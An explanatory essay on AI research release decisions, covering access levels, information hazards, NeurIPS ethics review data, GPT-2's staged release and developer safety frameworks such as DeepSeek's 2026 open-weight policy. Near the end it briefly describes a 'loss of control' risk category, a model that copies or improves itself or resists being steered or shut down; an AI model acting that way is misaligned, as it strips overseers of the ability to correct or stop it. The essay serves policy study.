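# Who should decide how AI research is released, and how those decisions should be made and paid for

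## What is being decided when AI research is released

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers produce papers, code, datasets and trained models, and they have long put much of this online for anyone to read, copy and run. Some of it could also help people who mean harm. For example, a program that imitates a particular person's voice is useful to both translators and fraudsters. Someone has to make a release decision, which is a choice about what becomes available, when, to whom and on what conditions. Release means making any research output (a paper, code, data, a model, or the use of a model) available to anyone outside the group that made it.

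Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, broke the problem into five questions:

1. What options exist for releasing a piece of research?
2. In which circumstances does each option apply?
3. What process produces the decision?
4. Who takes part in it?
5. Who manages all of this, and who pays?

The questions arose from an ongoing debate. In 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* raised the possibility of delaying or withholding some AI results for security reasons. Researchers who withheld results at the time usually did so to protect intellectual property. In February 2019, the company OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the full version of its language model GPT-2, and prominent researchers publicly attacked the decision. Whittlestone and Ovadya started from a conflict in the Montréal Declaration,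 a 2018 set of principles for responsible AI. One principle recommends restricting access when misuse would probably endanger public health or safety, while another asks that AI research stay open to everyone.

They hypothesized that most people who disagree about this differ less in their basic values than in their beliefs about three things: how large the dangers are (including the danger that secrecy concentrates power in a few rich laboratories), whether withholding research does any good, and whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon enough to make it worth setting up procedures now. They allowed that some people value openness for its own sake and would reject any restriction on principle.

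### The range of options

Ovadya and Whittlestone answered the first of their questions at more length in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (2019), which sorts the options along three dimensions. Synthetic media are audio, images, video and text that software generates or alters.

The content of a release may be a system that anyone can run, a system that others can modify, source code, training data, a trained model, a paper with more or less detail, or just an idea about how someone could misuse the technique. The Face2Face team described its technique for changing a person's facial expressions in video in real time but chose not to share the code.

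One decision is when to release the research. A group can release it at once, set a later date, reassess the risk at intervals (every two months, say), or wait for an outside event, such as another group publishing the same thing. It can also use staged release, releasing more capable versions or widening access in steps, with a check between steps. Computer security researchers have long practised a version of delay called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a weakness tells those who can fix it before telling the public.

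Distribution is the question of who gets access to the research. Besides full public access, Ovadya and Whittlestone listed case-by-case requests, a clearance system in which audited people or organisations may see everything up to a given safety level, and informal circles of trusted research groups with shared repositories. Case-by-case requests were already in use in 2019, but the vetting was crude. Researchers often just searched Google for the name of a stranger requesting their model to check whether the person was malicious.

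Hardly anyone chooses the most open option on all three dimensions. Few laboratories always publish systems that run out of the box, as Whittlestone and Ovadya pointed out, and many papers leave out details that another group would need for a straightforward replication. Researchers also choose which results get a press campaign. Their reasons are mostly practical or commercial, and Whittlestone and Ovadya added that these habits do not justify further restrictions. But researchers were routinely choosing among release options well before anyone connected those options with misuse.

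*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranged the options for release on a scale for generative systems, which produce content such as text and images. Solaiman, who worked at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, drew on systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022.

| Level of access | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement that the system exists | DeepMind's Gopher, Google's Imagen |
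| Gradual or staged | More over time, with research and monitoring in between | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own site or app, mostly typing in requests and reading results | Midjourney's image generator |
| Cloud-based or API | Use from other programs through an application programming interface (API), while the developer can track activity | OpenAI's GPT-3 at its first release |
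| Downloadable | A copy of the model, without some other parts such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The model and all its components, including data and code | EleutherAI's GPT-J, BigScience's BLOOM |

Toward the bottom of the table, outsiders can audit and study more, and the developer can control less. At the hosted, API or downloadable level, the developer can separately choose whether to give access to the public or only to selected people. One combination of these choices, called structured access, lets approved people use or study something under conditions without giving them a copy. Giving approved people a copy makes a leak much more likely, because researchers share files within their circles. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the model later, but someone leaked the model after 12 days.

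The leak exposed the weights, the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. A model has open weights when anyone can download, run and modify them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary of the spectrum at the publication of weights, because a developer can switch off a hosted model or an API but not the systems that other people have built from a downloaded copy. The same point underlies the advice in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) to offer closed or structured access first and publish weights only after a sufficient period without substantial harm.

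The scale fits some cases poorly. Staged release moves a system along the scale, and Solaiman noted that GPT-2, which was released this way, would by 2023 count as downloadable. The scale also measures what is available, which can differ from what people can do with it. Most people can't run a model too big for ordinary computers even if they can download it, while a hosted chatbot with an easy-to-use interface reaches millions. *Beyond Release* (2025) therefore separates release from access and also considers whether people have the resources to use a system, whether they find it usable, and whether it is useful to them.

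Some developers now include these distinctions in their safety frameworks, which are written policies on what they will do when a model reaches a stated level of danger. The Chinese company DeepSeek published one on 3 December 2026. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), approval to offer a model through DeepSeek's website or API does not cover publishing its weights. The company also plans to turn off its online service's filters when testing models it may release for download, since a downloaded copy would not necessarily include them.

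### How a release turns into harm

Which release option makes sense depends on how the research could get from a laboratory to someone who misuses it. Ovadya and Whittlestone used voice cloning as their running example. In 2019 it was fairly new, with good uses in translation and audio editing and obvious bad ones in scams and political propaganda. They loosely adapted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's typology of information hazards, which are risks that arise from spreading true information, and distinguished three kinds.

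A product hazard is software that someone can use for harm without modifying it, such as a free voice-cloning program. It mainly enables people with little skill or only a passing wish to cause trouble, who would never build such a tool themselves. A data hazard is detailed information, such as code, training data or a trained voice model, that a group with some technical ability could turn into a working tool without hiring good researchers. An attention hazard is research, or publicity about research, that draws people's attention to a harmful idea they had not considered, such as using a cloned voice for phishing.

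Remedies for one of these can make another worse. A researcher who avoids talking to journalists about cloned voices limits the attention hazard, but until the public starts to worry, telephone companies may see no reason to make caller numbers harder to fake, and online platforms may see no reason to build detectors. Whether an interview does more good than harm therefore depends on how far criminals have already got with the technology.

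Scammers have to get through several steps to adopt voice cloning. They have to notice that voices can be cloned and believe that it works, which is more likely if they already use something similar, like doctored audio clips. They may also have to convince a superior that the method is worth the money. Then they have to make it work. How hard that is depends on whether they need a machine-learning specialist or only a program, whether the published papers and code are enough to reproduce the result, and whether they can get round any consent requirement or audio watermark in the software. A gang that already runs telephone scams can add a cloned voice to its routine, and in the United States it also helped that callers could easily make a number look like a relative's. Finally, the method has to make money. Scammers may drop it if it is easy to detect or if they cannot tell whether it increases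 their takings.

Ovadya and Whittlestone call the movement along this path the access ratchet. Once access to a technology widens, it generally cannot narrow again, and an ability that is both easy and profitable to misuse is much harder to deal with than one that a few specialists can reproduce from a paper. The fact that nobody has misused a technique yet is therefore less reassuring than people often assume. Face2Face had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product, so the lack of misuse was little evidence of what would happen if someone did. Specialists had been able to generate fairly good synthetic faces for well over a year before websites let anyone do it instantly. Those faces suited people who make fake accounts, because a reverse image search finds no original.

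These cases illustrate the ratchet but don't show how often a release turns it, which the two authors did not try to measure. How much difference a single release makes depends on its marginal risk (the danger it adds to what people can already do without it) and on the chance of independent rediscovery (another group reaching the same result on its own). If a second group is a month behind, withholding the result delays it by about a month. Ovadya and Whittlestone thought even a delay could be worthwhile if defenders use it.

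### Papers, models and findings

The phrase "AI research" now covers three rather different things, and the five questions have different answers for each.

The oldest kind of release is the methods paper. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral dissertation for which Shevlane interviewed members of the AI research community, describes the usual pattern. A team changes something in a familiar training technique, compares the resulting model with similar ones on standard tasks, and writes up the result in about eight pages. Reviewers for a conference judge its scientific merit. After publication, the authors can insist on a citation but have no right under the conference system to stop anyone from applying the work. Because methods are general, their dangers are hard to see in a single manuscript. Ovadya and Whittlestone described a composition problem, in which two innocent-looking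 pieces of research combine into something dangerous, and a slow drip problem, in which a field advances so gradually that nobody can say which paper went too far. Reviewers who read papers one at a time will have difficulty noticing either problem.

Shevlane observed that AI scientists build the models they study, unlike a biologist who finds a new beetle, and that other people can repurpose those models. Scientists nevertheless customarily treat a model as evidence, because sharing it lets colleagues verify its makers' claims about performance better than any description would. Models were therefore released with what Shevlane called a kind of "diplomatic immunity". Unlike an idea in a paper, a particular model can be tested for dangerous abilities before release, and its developer can keep it on its own servers and let others use it without giving them a copy.

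The newest kind of output is a finding that a model made or helped to make. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published four papers of results from an internal research version of its model Claude. They included a theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption, which hides data in many-dimensional grids and which cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that Anthropic had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government. Researchers who had reviewed the paper told NPR that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that the attack fell far short of breaking the two US standards based on this mathematics, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for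 Post-Quantum Migration*.

Within days, the companies handled another case quite differently. In a joint statement with Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They announced that the weaknesses existed and posed no immediate threat, but withheld the methods and the exact dates of discovery. In Ovadya and Whittlestone's terms, they reduced the content, delayed its release, and gave the government access before the public. Even announcing that the weaknesses exist is something of an attention hazard, since it tells attackers that there is something to find. It also prompts system owners to move to newer standards, as the companies wanted.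 Because the methods are withheld, the public has to rely largely on the companies and the government to judge how severe the weaknesses are.

Methods papers, models and broken ciphers may need different people to decide on their release. Methods papers come from authors all over the world, many of them at universities, and other researchers in the same area are best able to understand them. A model's developer usually knows the system best and holds the only copy, though Solaiman cautioned that a single organisation rarely has the expertise to understand its wider effects. When a cipher is broken, the urgent questions are who runs the exposed systems and how fast they can replace them, and a government may know that better than a laboratory does. The same release procedures may not suit all three either. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) warned AI researchers against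 assuming that lessons from software vulnerabilities apply to their own work. A faked voice exploits a listener's trust, which no vendor can patch. The cryptographic findings of 2026, however, look much more like the weaknesses for which security researchers developed coordinated disclosure.

Assigning each category to a separate decider has a drawback, however, because the categories overlap in practice. A methods paper often comes with code and a trained model, and a model's finding may be published as a paper. Someone refused by one decider could try another, and nobody would be watching for dangerous combinations.

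At present, whoever controls the output decides how it is released. For papers, that is mostly the research field. Authors choose what to submit and post, conferences and journals choose what to accept, and some conferences have added an ethics review, which checks for possible harm separately from scientific quality. For models, it is mostly the developer (Solaiman, 2023). Governments have begun to take part through tests for dangerous abilities before a model is released. In June 2026, the US president asked companies to voluntarily share their most cyber-capable models up to 30 days before other partners get them (Gold, 2026, *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*). Another candidate is an independent review board, a standing group outside the team that did the work, which would advise or rule on release. Some academics have proposed this for foundation models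 (large models that others adapt to many tasks). The remaining option is to publish by default and give no one a veto, which is close to how AI researchers have long treated their papers and code.

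## The case for letting researchers, conferences and journals decide

Some people who want more care in releasing papers would still let researchers, conferences and journals decide, provided those groups start to judge possible harm as well as scientific quality.

Supporters argue that researchers understand their own work best. The people who developed a technique know what it can do, where it fails and what another group would need to copy it, and they know this while they can still change the project. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, concedes that people from other disciplines are needed to foresee indirect effects. But it starts with researchers, because an institution can only apply its policies to what researchers tell it.

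A conference needs no new legal power to act on that knowledge. Independent experts already judge each submission by the organisers' criteria. Researchers need acceptances to get jobs, tenure and grants, so a new criterion can change what thousands of authors do. It also affects industry, since many company researchers write and review papers for the same conferences.

Norms can also change quickly without a law requiring it. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, traced what other groups did in the eight months after OpenAI held back GPT-2. Hugging Face limited its release of a social chatbot and described how people could misuse it. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large version of GROVER, a similar language model, partly because of OpenAI's reasoning. The start-up AI21 Labs released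 a model no bigger than those already public. Connor Leahy, who had replicated the full GPT-2 on his own, dropped his plan to publish it to help establish a norm.

Crootof, a law professor, saw that an organisation could use safety as a pretext for commercial secrecy. She proposed that researchers say what a system can do and why they are withholding it. Others could then criticise poor reasons in public, and each dispute would make the norm clearer. She expected only partial compliance, as with any norm. Her few examples come from a small community that was watching a single controversy. Partial compliance is also a bigger problem here than with most norms, because one group that thinks the danger is small can publish what everyone else has withheld.

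### What the Partnership on AI proposed

The partnership took up the question in early March 2019, weeks after the GPT-2 announcement, at a dinner it hosted with OpenAI. According to Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, the guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. They had to decide whether to publish the paper, code, training data and trained model from a hypothetical breakthrough in, for example, video generation or the automatic detection of software vulnerabilities.

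A short survey followed, which the organisers called unscientific. The 20 AI researchers who answered split into three sizeable groups. One thought openness remains the best norm in almost all cases, another thought review before publication might be useful, and a third thought researchers should share such work within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field restricts openness at all, the norms and the review process should be the same everywhere, but even someone who opposed every restriction could agree with that. The survey doesn't show how common each view was in the field, because it covered only 20 guests at a dinner co-hosted by the company whose decision was in dispute.

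Partnership on AI later listed problems that make the case for a common standard clearer. In one, a team delays a release to work on safeguards, and a competitor uses the delay to launch a similar system without safeguards. In another, a team withholds its training data for safety reasons, and a conference that requires public data rejects its paper. In a third, a talented young researcher picks the employer with no internal review because publishing everything is better for a career.

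The 2021 white paper made six recommendations to three groups. Individual researchers should say in their papers what the work contributes, what it is for, what its consequences might be, and how much computing it took, from which readers can estimate the resources an attacker would need to train something similar. They should also make discussion of consequences a normal part of research. Research leaders should have teams consider harm from the first idea onwards, and should praise people who point out dangers in their own work. Conferences and journals should judge whether authors have thought seriously about consequences, and should set up a separate process for papers that may be too dangerous to publish in full.

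Judging a paper's discussion of its risks separately from the risks themselves matters because authors will hide a risk if they expect that admitting it will block publication. Under the proposal, ordinary reviewers would grade the discussion of consequences much as they grade the discussion of earlier literature, and would give credit for a frank account of a serious danger. A group from several disciplines would then assess the danger itself, using more evidence than the author's own statement. It would look for ways to publish the paper in some form, such as redacting part of it, releasing it in stages or giving code only to vetted people.

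Partnership on AI wanted authors to write more about consequences when their contribution was larger, but recognised that this gave them a reason to understate it. A small improvement can also lead to wide use of an already harmful technology. The white paper leaves such cases to the separate process.

Much of this built on a March 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and colleagues to use peer review to reduce the harm that computing does. In *It's Time to Do Something*, a post for a computing society's Future of Computing Academy, they wanted to make authors discuss the negative effects of their work as well as the positive ones. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), in a submission to the partnership based partly on two public workshops, wanted such statements at every conference and stricter requirements for riskier papers. It also wanted organisers to keep a record of papers rejected as too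 risky, with the subfield and the authors' institutions, so that others could check the process for discrimination.

### A paper's route through NeurIPS in 2026

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has published more about its ethics review than most. Suppose a team submits a paper in 2026 on a cheaper way to clone a voice.

The team has to follow the Code of Ethics in the NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook. Under the code, authors should say whether their approach could help people commit fraud or impersonate public figures. If a model has a high risk of misuse, they should release it only with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. If they expose a security weakness, they should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. They should also give enough information for others to reproduce their results. For a voice cloner, safeguards and reproducibility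 can conflict, and the authors have to find the balance themselves.

Authors who submit to NeurIPS must complete a checklist that covers reproducibility, research ethics and societal impact. A separate section on impact is optional and counts towards the nine-page limit.

Next, reviewers read the paper. On their form, they can report no concern or only a very minor one, report a clear major concern, or ask for expert help in any of eight areas, including "safety and security" and "deception and harassment". A clear violation, such as a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, goes straight to the area chair, the researcher who manages that paper's reviews. Under the handbook, a paper that ignores obvious dual uses does too, though it may only need revision. A reviewer who asks for an ethics review must not lower the paper's score while waiting for it.

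If someone flags the voice-cloning paper, it goes to the ethics reviewers. NeurIPS (2026) asked volunteers for this role to take up to five papers each, either in the main period from 6 to 20 July or in an emergency period that ran to 13 August. The ethics reviewers and the authors do not learn each other's names. The ethics reviewers describe the risks and suggest changes, the authors can reply, and the ordinary reviewers and the area chair take the comments into account. NeurIPS does not tell the public which papers reviewers flagged.

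Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS cannot reject papers. The area chair and a more senior colleague decide, as they do for any other paper. In extreme cases the program chairs, who run paper selection, can reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality. NeurIPS says such rejections are rare and that in past cases it gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. If a violation is discovered later, the conference can revoke the paper's publication status and inform the authors' institutions.

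There is still no common standard of the kind the dinner guests wanted. At FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, the program chairs must study each flagged paper themselves and confirm the concern before they may bring in more reviewers, according to FAccT (2026). Natural-language researchers share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, whose *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* warn reviewers that a paper does not need an ethics review just because it uses data or human annotators.

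### What authors wrote and what reviewers caught

The 2020 conference was the first to require a statement of broader impact, covering both good and bad outcomes. The call for papers also allowed rejection on ethical grounds, but not because of the statement itself. Researchers with very theoretical work could write that broader impact was not applicable.

Authors disagreed about what the organisers wanted. Partnership on AI pointed out that the US National Science Foundation uses "broader impacts" to mean the benefits that grant applicants promise, and some authors followed that usage. Some discussed only harms, and others included research integrity and the treatment of participants. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research* sorted passages from the statements into themes and found no new themes after 300 statements. Authors did discuss harms and ways to reduce them, but the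 repetition fits the partnership's worry that everyone working on, say, face recognition would copy the same general risks and leave out what their own paper added.

Authors also had little reason to put effort into the text. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact*, surveyed researchers about the exercise. More than 75% of those who had submitted a paper believed that the statements had no influence on the decision, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would assess them. These beliefs could be wrong, but an author who holds them will probably write something short and safe.

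A 2018 proposal became a rule at a leading conference within about two years, which supports the claim that norms move quickly. But NeurIPS replaced the required statement with the checklist a year later, which shows that organisers can also soften a rule quickly. When authors can choose, most leave the discussion out. The 2021 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics did not require a section on ethics or impact, and 90 of its 572 long papers (15.7%) had one under a recognisable heading. The next year, 141 of 604 did (23.3%).

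NeurIPS organisers published counts of ethics reviews for several years. The later figures come from *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) and the organisers' own report (NeurIPS, 2023).

| Year | Papers in ethics review | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
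| 2020 | 13 reviewed, all of them otherwise likely to be accepted | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021 | 265 flagged out of 9,122 (2.9%) | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions that the authors then met |
| 2022 | 419 flagged in the main track, 81 in the datasets track | 4 datasets papers recommended for rejection or conditional acceptance |
| 2023 | 502 flagged out of 13,321 (3.8%) | Only the flags reported |

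The counts are rough. The 2023 organisers reported 362 main-track flags for the previous year, while Luccioni and colleagues gave 419. The jump after 2020 is partly due to a change of policy. From 2021, ethics reviewers read every flagged paper, including those with no chance of acceptance. The organisers wanted to educate authors more than to police them, and they had some success. Authors replied to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews in 2021, and some told the organisers that the comments had improved their papers.

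The process was an unreliable filter for dangerous work. In 2021, 97% of the flagged papers had a flag from only one reviewer. That year NeurIPS ran an experiment in which two separate committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only 3 papers appeared on both lists. Chance would have produced an overlap of less than one paper, so the reviewers were responding to real differences between papers, but a paper flagged by one committee had only about a one-in-seven chance of being flagged by the other.

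Ethics reviewers did not agree much better among themselves. Based on the percentages that Bengio and colleagues reported, when two ethics reviewers read the same flagged paper, both found a problem in about 39% of cases, neither did in about 35%, and they split in the remaining 26%. Some reviewers had flagged papers simply because they disliked them.

Late in the 2021 process, the organisers searched the submissions for keywords and found papers that reviewers had not flagged on surveillance and on generating faces and voices, topics that raise concerns about misuse. So a text search might well have brought the voice-cloning paper to an ethics reviewer even if no expert had raised concerns. The organisers recommended running this search routinely, which would take little effort and would not depend on who read the paper. But a keyword search only catches topics that someone already knows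 to be sensitive.

Most of the concerns reviewers flagged were not about misuse. The category closest to it, "inappropriate potential applications and impact", applied to 52 of the 265 flagged papers in 2021 and 76 of 395 in the main track in 2023. The rest concerned matters such as bias, privacy, plagiarism and the handling of data. Similarly, in 2021 the North American computational linguistics conference, NAACL, accepted seven papers conditionally after ethics review, and for most of them the conditions were clarifications about research on human subjects (*Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, 2021). These are real problems that reviewers can check against documents, but a volunteer with five papers to review in a fortnight is less able to forecast whether a stranger will misuse a technique in two years' time.

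### Whether review comes too late

However good the ethics reviewers are, they may see the voice-cloning paper only after its method can be misused. NeurIPS lets authors post a preprint under their own names before or during review. If the team posts the paper on the day it submits, the method will be online well before ethics review starts in July, and rejecting the paper will not reduce access to it.

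Rejection denies authors prestige, which they can try to get elsewhere. In 2021 authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% of all submissions. Some flagged papers were just weak, and nobody reported where the withdrawn ones went. Rejection doesn't affect groups that never submit to a conference. The partnership acknowledged that AI research sometimes skips peer review, and a company can publish a model with a blog post.

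The work is also finished by the time anyone reviews it, and the team has already spent the money, trained the model and started to expect credit. Several guests at the 2019 dinner made this point, and Leibowicz and colleagues concluded from it that avoiding a dangerous project may be better than completing it and then not publishing.

Supporters of letting the field decide reply that review should start earlier, as the white paper recommended to research leaders. It predicted that conferences would then rarely need to withhold anything. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggested that researchers publish the results they expect, including social effects, before they begin, as many psychologists already do with their plans for experiments. It feared that a statement written afterwards would become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research.

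Earlier review addresses the timing problem but changes who decides, because proposals go to supervisors, employers or funders rather than conferences. Funders can also attach conditions to their grants. In 2021 Partnership on AI found that universities generally had no process for this beyond institutional review boards. Those committees protect people who take part in research and were not designed to consider what others do with the results. Some companies reviewed projects internally but rarely published details. Supporters who make this reply therefore give up part of the original case, which relied on review processes that already existed.

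Less is also known at the start of a project. A proposal for a general training method may have no obvious harmful use, and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. In one of the partnership's scenarios, a team discovers serious risks halfway through a project whose funder requires it to publish everything openly. Early reviewers would have approved that project, so early review can't replace a check at the end.

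Publishing the forecast would create an attention hazard, because it would publicly list ways that planned research could cause harm before anyone had built a defence. The partnership worried that even ordinary impact statements might give criminals a roadmap. It suggested redacting them, or having authors submit the discussion of risks privately as a condition of acceptance. Keeping the forecast private would preserve most of the benefit of the Montreal proposal, because authors would still have to think about possible harms before starting their research.

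Ethics review at submission might also affect which projects researchers choose, if they expect the questions. Luccioni and colleagues, who chaired the 2022 ethics review, wrote that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had set up reviews that bear on project approval and had cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. This is the organisers' own account of their influence, and it doesn't show whether any project changed. But supporters of letting the field decide are counting on this mechanism, in which a conference rule prompts employers and universities to review work before it is submitted.

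NeurIPS already requires authors whose research involves human participants to have followed their institution's approval process, or an informal equivalent such as a review by peers where no formal one exists. It could require a similar review for misuse before work begins, so that a team submitting a voice cloner would have to say who considered the dangers and what changed as a result. Authors at rich institutions would find this rule easier to meet. In 2022, Luccioni and colleagues considered requiring formal review boards for data collection but decided against it because access to such boards varies so much between countries.

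## The case for letting developers decide

Conference reviewers see research only after the authors have finished it, and companies never submit many of their most capable models to conferences. The main reason to let developers make decisions about their models is that they are involved from the start.

A developer knows things about its model that outsiders can't easily learn. Its staff chose the training data, watched abilities appear in earlier versions, and can run the model with its refusals switched off. They can test it before anyone else and change it the next day if they dislike the result. Until the company publishes the weights, it normally holds the only copy, so it can cancel a launch without a hearing or court order, or switch off a hosted model within a day. A government agency would first have to get access, learn the system and draft an order. Supporters also say the developer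 bears the blame, because journalists, customers and courts would turn first to the company if its chatbot helped someone make a weapon.

The argument from blame is the weakest of these. A company can trace misuse of a hosted model through its logs, but harm from a copy that a stranger downloaded, altered and renamed may never be traced. The developer also collects the revenue from a release, while most of the harm from misuse falls on other people. This objection doesn't affect the arguments from knowledge and speed, which don't depend on the developer's motives. They show that a developer has to take part in any decision about its model. Whether it should make the final decision depends on how developers have used that power.

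### GPT-2 as the first large trial

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in the post *Better Language Models and Their Implications*. The model had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could often write several convincing paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abuse on social media. It published a paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the largest version, the training data and the training code. It said it was not sure this was the right decision, and promised to discuss its release strategy publicly again in six months.

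| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters (OpenAI first gave the figure as 117 million) | Published the paper |
| May | 355 million | Gave the two larger versions to selected partners for research |
| 20 August | 774 million | Published a report on the first six months |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Published a tool for detecting the model's text |

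In May, OpenAI said that before the second step it had considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of model, and how much a person still had to select and edit. It had also looked for evidence of misuse and estimated how soon other groups would build and publish something similar.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, is OpenAI's main account of the results. Solaiman worked at OpenAI at the time and published the scale of access levels four years later. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. The full model was about twice the size of the 774-million-parameter version but hardly more convincing, which was a good argument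 that publishing it would add little danger.

However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on a small set of chosen texts) to write propaganda for their ideology. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company warned that platforms would need to use other methods too. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November, though it acknowledged it could not know of every threat.

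The nine months gave researchers time to run these studies and build the detector before the full model was public. It is unclear whether the delay prevented any harm, because there would also have been no misuse if the danger had been small from the start. Other groups were also replicating the model during the delay. OpenAI controlled every part of the trial, including the partners, the questions and the dates. It never said what finding would lead it to withhold the full model permanently, so nobody outside could tell in November whether the model had passed.

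### How a safety framework works as a rule

A safety framework is meant to fill that gap by setting the consequences before the results are known. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, compares frameworks from 12 developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the South Korean company Naver. The elements they share include thresholds at which an ability becomes severely dangerous, protection of the model's weights against theft, and safeguards on the use of a released model.

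A framework used as a decision rule has four parts, which are usually illustrated with biological weapons. The first is a threshold. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training to create a known biological threat. The second is a test. Staff may ask the model to solve problems that come up in laboratory work, or compare how novices do with and without its help. Testers can easily underestimate a model, so a careful developer tests a version that doesn't refuse requests and treats a model that comes close to the threshold as if it had crossed it.

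If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add specified safeguards before release, such as filters on dangerous requests, monitoring of accounts and tighter security around the weights. Finally, the developer has to sign off. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board of directors oversees them.

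The rule improves on the GPT-2 procedure because the company commits to it before knowing how much a particular model will earn. But people still have to use judgment to apply it. They decide what counts as meaningful help and whether the tests were hard enough, and the safeguards often come from their own colleagues. The company's leaders can then overrule the group that examined the evidence.

A framework is also easy to write. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample written for an imaginary developer, with placeholder sections to fill in. It draws mainly on the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and METR put it in the public domain. The sample helps small companies that can't afford a policy team, but it also lets a company publish a respectable framework without changing anything it does.

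Two of the shared elements stop working when a developer publishes the weights, so a company that does this needs a different rule. Protecting the weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them, and the developer can't filter requests to a model that runs on someone else's computer.

### DeepSeek's rule for downloadable models

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, became famous for open-weight models. On 3 December 2026 it posted its safety framework, the 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, in the Transparency Center of its website. According to Exame, the company wrote that the question is rarely whether to release, but through which channel and on what conditions.

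The company had earlier disclosed little about its safety testing. DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, according to Singer (2025), *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. They promised to search for severe threats by red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model do harm) and to be open about what their models can do. In September 2025, South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* reported that, according to a person familiar with the matter, DeepSeek had tested its models for the most serious risks. But the company had published no results. When it released its V3.2 model that December, the accompanying documentation did not mention any pre-release safety tests, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. Outsiders could not tell whether DeepSeek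 had skipped the tests or kept them private.

This was normal in the Chinese industry. The Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026) cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers, or about 31, had published safety test results.

Under the new policy, DeepSeek will compare every model it might offer for download with the strongest open-weight model and the best closed model available at the time. Closed models are those that people can use only through a service. DeepSeek will make the comparison separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation (such as deceiving people on a large scale), and loss of control. Loss of control covers a model that copies or improves itself, or that people can no longer reliably steer or shut down. TechNode's *DeepSeek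 sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that each area gets its own level, whatever the model's overall ranking.

| Level in a risk area | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least as strong as that model, but weaker than the leading closed models | An analysis of how close the model comes to DeepSeek's red lines, safeguards, tests without service filters, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
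| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | No publication unless the red-line analysis finds a margin of safety, which DeepSeek records internally; the committee must also approve |

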